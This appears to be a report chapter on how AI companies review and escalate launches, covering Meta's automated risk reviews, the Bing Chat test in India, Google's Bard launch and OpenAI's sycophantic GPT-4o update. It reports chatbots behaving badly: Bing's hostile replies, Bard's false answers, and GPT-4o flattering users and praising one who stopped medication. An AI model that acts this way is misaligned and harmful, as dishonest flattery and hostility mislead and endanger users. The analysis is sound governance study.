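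These correlations are based on what people said about their own workplaces, and the surveys didn't use a random sample of companies. An organisation may add a change board because it has fragile old systems or has just had a bad outage. The board could then prevent many failures and still leave the organisation with an average failure rate. The surveys also compared companies with different approval rules, and didn't follow what happened when a company dropped a rule.

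The measure of failure is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI safety. It counts changes that degraded the service and needed repair, and it gives a brief outage the same weight as a disaster. If 100 of a company's 1,000 changes fail and one of those is catastrophic, a board that stopped only the catastrophic change would reduce the failure rate from 10% to 9.9%, a difference no survey of this kind could detect. DORA's results are a good reason not to send routine, reversible updates to a distant committee, but they provide very little evidence about how to review a new model with dangerous abilities.

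### Sensitive uses at Microsoft

Google's fast path for launches depends on technical features such as traffic, while Microsoft sorts AI systems by how they could affect people. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022), a product team assesses the likely effects of its system and handles most cases itself. It must report the system to the Office of Responsible AI as a "sensitive use" if the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office then reviews the case and can add requirements.

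The pharmacy chatbot would qualify because it could cause injury, even if it used little computing power and had few customers. A rule based on traffic alone might have put it on the fast path.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, which produces text or images. The figures show that teams do send cases up, but how many they should have sent but didn't is unknown. Much depends on whether teams recognise hard cases, as in any system where only those are sent up. Microsoft's categories help because they give teams a fairly concrete question about consequences to answer, though a team with a deadline still has an incentive to answer it optimistically. Microsoft also had a joint safety board with OpenAI for some products built on OpenAI's models.

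### Meta's questionnaires

Meta moved its risk reviews toward a self-service checklist like Google's, but for a wider range of harms. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond, citing internal documents, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human assessors had to approve an update before it went out to Meta's billions of users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People outside the team would review a project only if it raised new risks or the team asked them to.

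Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta judges them on. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking that missed significant risks. An unnamed former executive expected more harmful changes to reach the public because products would launch faster and with less opposition. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

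Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in a discussion hosted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people had looked through past decisions for parts they could write down in advance as rules, such as those for deleting data, and that a system would apply those rules. Anything the system flagged or the rules didn't cover would go to a person.

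The two accounts are more similar than they sound. In Sherman's version, people make the decision when they write the rule, perhaps months before anyone designs the product. If the questionnaire raises no flag, the product can launch without anyone outside the team looking closely at it. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that assessing risk requires understanding who will use a product, in what context and who else it will affect, not just its technical structure. A questionnaire can include questions about context, but the person answering has to know about the risk already.

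Automation could still improve Meta's reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. If the system frees those experts to concentrate on difficult cases, they may catch more serious risks.

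A company that replaces human review of routine launches with a questionnaire may miss fewer serious risks or more, depending on how it uses the reviewers' time it saves. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company reviews 30,000 launches a year, and that 1% of the 27,000 routine launches and 10% of the 3,000 difficult ones carry a serious risk. Human reviewers catch 80% of these risks in both groups, so they miss 54 in the routine launches and 60 in the difficult ones, or 114 in total. A questionnaire catches only 70% of the risks in routine launches, so it misses 81. If the reviewers use the time saved to catch 95% of the risks in difficult launches, they miss 15 there, and the total falls to 96. If the company instead dismisses some reviewers and the rest still catch only 80% of the risks in difficult launches, the total rises to 141.

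In October 2025 Meta let go of more than 100 people in its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cited The New York Times. Protti told employees that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had produced more accurate results. In March 2026 he wrote that AI now did a first pass in most cases while experts checked its accuracy, and that the goal was for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He reported "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for how many risks either process had missed.

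### Chatbot rules with senior approval

Approval by senior staff had also failed at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters obtained *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News reported in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* that the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

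Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

If Stone was right, several senior functions had approved a text that contradicted the company's own policies; otherwise, they had accepted the passages knowingly. It would be a little surprising if everyone had simply missed the problem, since three independent reviewers, each with a 50% chance of noticing it, would all miss it only one time in eight. More plausibly, reviewers in each function read mainly for their own concerns and relied on the others for the rest, or somebody noticed the problem and let it pass. The public record doesn't show which.

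A mistake in a central rule also affects every team that follows it. If each product team had written its own standards, some would probably have been worse than Meta's, but it is unlikely that all of them would have contained this error. A contractor who doubted the rule would also have been questioning something that lawyers and an ethicist had already approved. Automated review carries the same risk. The content standards were separate from the risk questionnaires, but any system that checks products against written rules will reliably approve whatever those rules wrongly allow.

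Documents from a lawsuit brought by New Mexico's attorney general suggest a different failure, in which Meta's chief executive rejected a warning that had reached him. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents.

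The state selected these messages for its lawsuit, so they may leave out others that would put Zuckerberg's decision in a better light. If the state's account is correct, better communication would not have helped. NASA's launch director said he would have waited if he had heard the engineers' objection, whereas Zuckerberg, who had the final say, seems to have heard Meta's safety staff and decided against them.

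### What Meta has changed

Most of the changes Meta has announced since then protect young users directly. It first restricted teenagers to chatbot characters focused on education and creativity, one of several steps that a spokesperson called "interim changes" (The Decoder, 2025). In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to its existing AI characters worldwide (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). In July it said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). By October parents could see the topics their children raised in the Meta AI app, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Staff had reportedly asked for parental controls without success before Meta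 introduced them, following press reports and a lawsuit.

Meta has also had to pay for harm that it previously did not have to account for. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) announced a settlement of about $18 billion over ten years with 52 attorneys general. The agreement sets time limits, night-time blocks and other protections for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook. About $5.3 billion of the settlement is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. The agreement could make Meta's leaders more cautious about other products, because they can now expect the company to pay for a larger share of any harm it causes.

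Less is known about whether Meta has changed how it approves its chatbot rules. The company declined to give Reuters the revised standards. The best-documented change in how Meta makes internal decisions is its greater use of automated review, which began before the scandal over those rules and has continued since.

### Staff who raise concerns

These systems all rely on someone being willing to point out a problem that the checklist missed. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose work involved AI ethics at technology companies. Many had no authority to make product teams cooperate, so they had to persuade them. They struggled to get attention as a launch approached, and the harms they worried about were hard to express in the metrics companies use to reward teams. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended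 on, so a tester might lose the one manager who took her concerns seriously when that manager moved to another product.

Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical issues took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns at work. These concerns ranged from a single bug to the purpose of an entire product. People's willingness to object depended partly on whether they could afford to lose the job and whether they needed it to stay in the country.

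Lancaster, Schulenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI professionals about responsibility for biased systems. Their study's title quotes a participant: *"It's Everybody's Role to Speak Up... But Not Everyone Will"*. They concluded that people often lacked the power or support to act on what they knew, and that technical skill was not the main obstacle. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the laboratory experiments, but engineers have an added reason to stay silent, because they can lose far more by speaking up than a student could by reporting a seizure.

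These studies rely on small groups of volunteers, and people with bad experiences may be more likely to take part. The studies can't show how often companies ignore a sound warning, or how often managers rightly overrule a mistaken one. But they do make it doubtful that a team will use its discretion cautiously just because one member has noticed a danger. Ines is more likely to be heard if the company decides before the launch which findings will stop it, as Google does with its error budget. She can then report what she found without having to win an argument with her manager.

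## The launches of Bing Chat and Bard

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and Google released a rival, Bard, about six weeks later. Both companies were in a hurry because OpenAI's ChatGPT had become very popular since its launch in November 2022. Both also employed people to review such products before release, but critics say escalation failed at both companies. Microsoft tried out a new model on users in India before the board responsible for reviewing it had done so. At Google, two reviewers sent a warning up through the normal channel, and people disagree about what their manager did to it on the way.

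### The Deployment Safety Board

Bing's chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The board's processes dated from 2021. Any model that reached a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on had to go to the board for review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a product. Staff prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, and the board also examined the model's capabilities.

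Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards in place. A launch that skipped the joint board would therefore undergo only Microsoft's review.

A board like this can review only the models that people bring to it, and Microsoft could run one without the board's help. Lokmat Times, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's model (the weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The approval requirement therefore depended on Microsoft's staff choosing to follow it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority over a test, but whoever could run the model had real authority.

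### The test in India

Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. The chatbot's code name was Sydney. In 2022 Bing also ran a "flight", a trial on a limited number of real users, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The joint board had not reviewed this trial beforehand. Microsoft confirmed all of this only in June 2024, after first denying it.

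Some users in India had disturbing conversations with the chatbot. On 23 November 2022 one of them, Deepa Gupta, reported on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but found that they resembled what other people encountered after the public launch. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service representative who answered asked whether this was a Bing issue.

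These replies show that Microsoft overlooked some of what its testing in India had turned up. They may have come from one of the older models rather than GPT-4, so they don't show that the GPT-4 trial itself went badly. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Trying a product on a few users first is sensible, as Google's staged rollouts illustrate, but it protects other users only if someone reads the complaints and knows which product they are about.

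### The denial and the correction

The missing approval became public when Daniel Kokotajlo told Roose (2024), a New York Times reporter, that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. He spoke on the record, but he had heard about the missing approval from others.

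Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it. The NZ Herald's version of Roose's article includes this denial and no correction. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also noted the denial, and said that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed.

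After the article appeared, Shaw issued a second statement saying that Microsoft had done "more research" and found that Bing had indeed run the small trial with an early version of GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

The most charitable reading is that the people Shaw asked the first time didn't know. If so, Microsoft had no readily available record of which models it had shown to the public and who had approved them. Without such a record, a review board can't check whether teams are following its rules.

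Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is also a little odd, since Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021. The board may have changed its name or membership. His second statement doesn't establish who decided to run the trial, either. An engineer may have thought the trial too small to count as a release, or an executive may have known the rule and ignored it. Only the first would be a clear example of a bad local decision.

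Approving a trial after it has begun is much less useful than approving it beforehand. A board can still stop the trial or demand changes, but it can't undo what users have seen, and a refusal would embarrass colleagues who have gone ahead. Microsoft could reasonably answer that a small trial of a search feature posed little danger and that companies find faults through small trials. That is a good argument for reviewing small trials quickly, but not for letting the team that wants the trial decide that no review is necessary, particularly for a model whose abilities outsiders have never tested.

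### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors, which could have challenged Microsoft, found out about the Indian test by accident. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, failed to tell the directors about it. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman’s OpenAI ouster* (2025) likewise reported that the independent directors heard of the test informally.

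According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023. They had several other grievances, including his ownership of an OpenAI investment fund, so it's impossible to say how much the test mattered.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".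 Madhyamam places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker article, but Microsoft had made it nearly two years earlier. The main new claim in 2026 was that OpenAI had advised against the test.

Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff who didn't tell their superiors. In that case, communication failed within OpenAI as well as between the two companies. A director who hears about a test in a corridor conversation can ask questions about it later but can't stop it.

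### The public launch of Bing Chat

OpenAI separately warned Microsoft about the public launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pointed out the risks of releasing a chatbot based on its unfinished model. The companies disagreed over timing, and Microsoft was free to reject the advice. According to Shaw, the public launch had the approval that the Indian trial lacked.

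Some Microsoft employees had been worried since about May 2022. In several documents, ethicists and other employees warned that the technology could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today. Three people involved in the work said ethics experts couldn't get answers about the data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people had access to the training data and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

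Microsoft says it did a good deal of safety work before the launch. It tested the model with OpenAI by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming. A team from several disciplines then ran many rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, while other testers used it as ordinary customers would. Microsoft developed metrics for harmful content, claims not supported by a source, and "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), and repeated the measurements whenever the product changed. It also added filters and links to sources, and opened Bing to a limited group first.

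This work didn't stop the chatbot from becoming hostile and strange in long conversations, which made headlines. Before the end of February, Microsoft had limited each conversation to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported. Microsoft's paper includes limits on conversation length among the steps the company took to manage Bing's risks, but Microsoft added the five-turn limit after the launch. Someone who had followed up Gupta's complaint in November might have thought of it earlier.

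How bad this was depends on which harms one considers. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now "about things that can be fixed later". Insulting replies to a limited group of users were arguably fixable later, since engineers reduced the problem within weeks. But any damage to people's critical thinking, which concerned the ethicists, would build up slowly, and a software update couldn't reverse it. Schillace's rule doesn't help a company tell which harms can be fixed later, and a company in a race will be tempted to assume that most can.

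### The warning about Bard

Google had been more cautious than Microsoft before ChatGPT appeared. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. Then in December 2022 its senior leaders declared a "code red", according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents. Employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called the products "experiments".

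The people who were supposed to review those products also came under pressure. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives from a council that reviewed advanced technology. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group, attended and later described the meeting to her staff in a recording that The New York Times reviewed. She recalled Walker telling the executives that releasing AI was "the company priority" and asking, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

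In December, Gennai told her group that it might have to compromise. Google scored products' readiness in several categories, and child safety still had to reach 100%. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch instead of 99%. If the score is the share of tests a product passes, going from 99% to 85% allows fifteen times as many failures. Gennai led the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, whereas in the pharmacy example a launch team proposed loosening the limit.

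Google asked employees to try Bard before its release, and many were alarmed. In screenshots that Bloomberg saw, one worker called it "a pathological liar" and another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. Others at Google thought the company had run enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

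In March, two members of Gennai's team completed a formal risk evaluation. According to Bloomberg's sources, they found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai "overruled" their evaluation. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

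### Gennai's and Google's replies

Gennai disputed this account in two statements. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and escalated the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said that group decided it was appropriate to proceed with a "limited experimental launch", with continued pre-training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

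She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also said further training, guardrails and disclaimers had made the chatbot safer.

Google told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that Google was continuing to invest in the teams that applied its AI principles. He said the company used those principles and its internal governance to share advances responsibly.

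The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose a draft lists five risks, rates two of them "high" and advises against the launch. The manager adds two more risks, decides that the "high" ratings rest on a mistake and lowers them to "medium", then removes the advice because reviewers aren't meant to give any. She can truthfully say that she added risks and corrected errors, even though the reviewers are also right that she removed their recommendation and made the dangers look smaller. An executive will probably find the new version more reassuring, although it is longer.

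Whether the original ratings were wrong remains in dispute. Only the two versions of the document could settle that, and neither news report reproduced them. In the statements the reports quoted, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation, and her point about the reviewers' role would explain why she might have done so.

Her view of that role is defensible. Reviewers can be good at finding risks without being the right people to weigh them against a product's benefits, and many companies separate advice from decisions. But senior leaders can keep the final say and still read the reviewers' recommendations. If they receive only a list of risks, they can't tell whether the people who studied Bard most closely thought those risks were tolerable.

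### Comparing the failures

Microsoft's case is better documented than Google's. A Microsoft spokesman confirmed that the trial took place without prior review, the complaints from India appeared on a public forum, and Parakhin made his remarks under his own name. The claim that the joint board then did nothing comes from Kokotajlo, and the claim that OpenAI had advised against the trial comes from The New Yorker. For Google, journalists had a recording about the Walker meeting and screenshots of employees' comments, but the central allegation, that Gennai altered the evaluation, comes from unnamed people. She has confirmed that she changed it but disputes what the changes amounted to.

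The two cases call for different remedies. The board didn't see a summary of the trial in India in time, so a better summary would have made no difference. Microsoft and OpenAI could have used technical controls to keep outside users from accessing the model until the board had recorded its approval, with a quick procedure for small trials. At Google, the evaluation reached people who could stop the launch. If the unnamed sources are right, the problem resembles the one in the Challenger teleconference, where managers between the engineers and the launch director changed the recommendation. Requiring the reviewers' original text to accompany any edited version would take almost no effort.

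Such a rule might not have stopped Bard. Google's leaders had themselves decided how quickly to move, and they probably knew about the doubts, since thousands of employees were reading complaints about the chatbot. But with the original recommendation in front of them, they would at least have had to reject it knowingly. It would then have been easier to establish which of the "group of senior leaders" was responsible for the launch.

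In both cases, the label given to the release also mattered a good deal. Microsoft's trial was called a "small flight", and Google's launch an "experiment". According to Gennai, the "experiment" label took away the reviewers' say over whether Bard should go ahead. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reported that she also defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demos did not typically go through the same review steps. An anonymous former employee flatly rejected this. Bloomberg's sources said that most ethics reviews of Google's products were voluntary anyway, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. If the people who want to launch a product can also label it an experiment, they can choose how strict its review will be. A limit on the number of users would give them less room to do this.

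The changes that followed mostly concerned the products and how the companies tested them. By October 2023 Microsoft was introducing consistent red teaming of high-risk generative AI products by a group independent of the product teams, and was preparing to bring in outside testers for powerful new models. This could give reviewers better evidence, but it wouldn't by itself stop a team from skipping a review. In March 2023 Microsoft had laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, after moving most of the team's members to other groups in October 2022. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Google promised further training and stronger guardrails for Bard, but in its published replies it did not mention any change to how reviewers' recommendations reach senior leaders.

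## Changes to models already in use: GPT-4o and Grok

At Google, labeling a new product an "experiment" loosened its review. An update to an existing product can get a light review even without such a label, because companies designed their strictest release reviews for new models.

Developers can change a chatbot that people already use in three main ways. They can train the model further, edit its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), or alter the software that assembles those instructions. The last two need no training and can take effect within minutes. The product keeps its name in all three cases, so it may be unclear whether a rule about "new models" applies.

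Many gates are also designed to catch new dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that starts flattering its users has gained none, so the update can fall outside OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, says that on 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses under the framework before release. Ten days later, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication.

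### How user feedback changed GPT-4o

AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to please users even when that means being dishonest or acting against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces it to the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published guide to model behaviour), and whether users like it.

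For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If feedback carries 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores 7.6 and the flattering one 6.3. If three changes each shift 10% of the weight from the main signal to signals that favour flattery as user feedback does, an engineer who tests any one change alone will still see the candid answer score higher.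 With all three, the candid answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9. Only a test of the combined model could reveal this, and the test would have to measure flattery.

OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT prompted users to choose between pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on the choices. Early versions trained heavily this way gained little on internal tests of science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

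The system prompt may have made things worse. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that this prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and that OpenAI changed the wording after withdrawing the update.

### What the testers noticed

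Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, to test maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception and false claims mainly to track progress over time. In-house experts also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally called a "vibe check", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

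None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged it, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

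Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the update for The New York Times and interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

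A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team named the problem on Slack but not in its test results. In that case, the people deciding may not have known that the team had identified sycophancy. If they had read the Slack channel, OpenAI's account understates what they knew.

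OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back a GPT-4o update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI refers to the decision-makers only as "we". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't name who made the final decision. Georgetown Law listed who authorised the release among the questions OpenAI had yet to answer. It is therefore unclear whether the product organisation decided alone or more senior executives approved the launch.

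### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman acknowledged had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima found that the model was still sycophantic after the rollback. When engineers compare each update only with the one before, an old fault becomes part of the standard for judging new ones, much as O-ring erosion did at NASA.

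Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Researchers still disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises, but if ChatGPT contributed, much of the harm probably came from versions that OpenAI had never identified as failures in its checks.

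### Why the usage figures prevailed

The A/B result was poor evidence on the point in dispute. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether users like it. It is easy to see why the result still prevailed, since it was a number and the testers had only an impression.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new version has a 20% chance of being seriously sycophantic, and that a sycophantic version wins its A/B test 90% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. If the version wins, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to 27%. Suppose also that expert testers find a sycophantic version "off" 60% of the time and a sound one 15% of the time. If they find this version off, the chance rises further, to 60%. On these assumptions, the good A/B result is a small reason for concern and the testers' unease is a much larger one.

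An average also hides harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about seven people in an A/B test with 10,000 users. Even if the new version made all seven much worse, their effect on average satisfaction would be too small to detect, and they might well give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it would not have found them that way either.

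Whether users return each day is an especially poor measure for a chatbot. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but it does show that more use can't be taken as a sign of greater wellbeing. An error budget based on the same usage figures would have missed the problem too.

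Low's repost describes internal dashboards that showed GPT-4o's effect on the number of daily users, which OpenAI celebrated in staff meetings. One person who had worked on the model said that training on user signals produced a "'wow' bump". A tester who opposed HH was asking colleagues to give up a visible gain because of a harm she couldn't yet measure.

OpenAI's choice was understandable at the time. Impressions can be wrong, experts on tone may dislike a new style, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off would release very little. But OpenAI lacked a way to test the impression before deciding, even though the testers' complaint was specific enough to test. An evaluator could have given HH and several older versions 200 weak business plans and counted how many each version praised.

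### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May 2025 set out changes to the release process:

- Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B results look good.
- Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
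- Add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Of OpenAI's promises, better testing has the most evidence behind it. In August 2025 OpenAI reported sycophancy results in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-5. The main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o in offline tests. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in both kinds of test, which had missed the problem in April.

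OpenAI also began to publish more about its updates. When it changed how GPT-5 handled distressed users on 3 October, it released safety results comparing the new version with the one from August. That month it also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. These steps came about six months after the GPT-4o update. In July, Georgetown Law had noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

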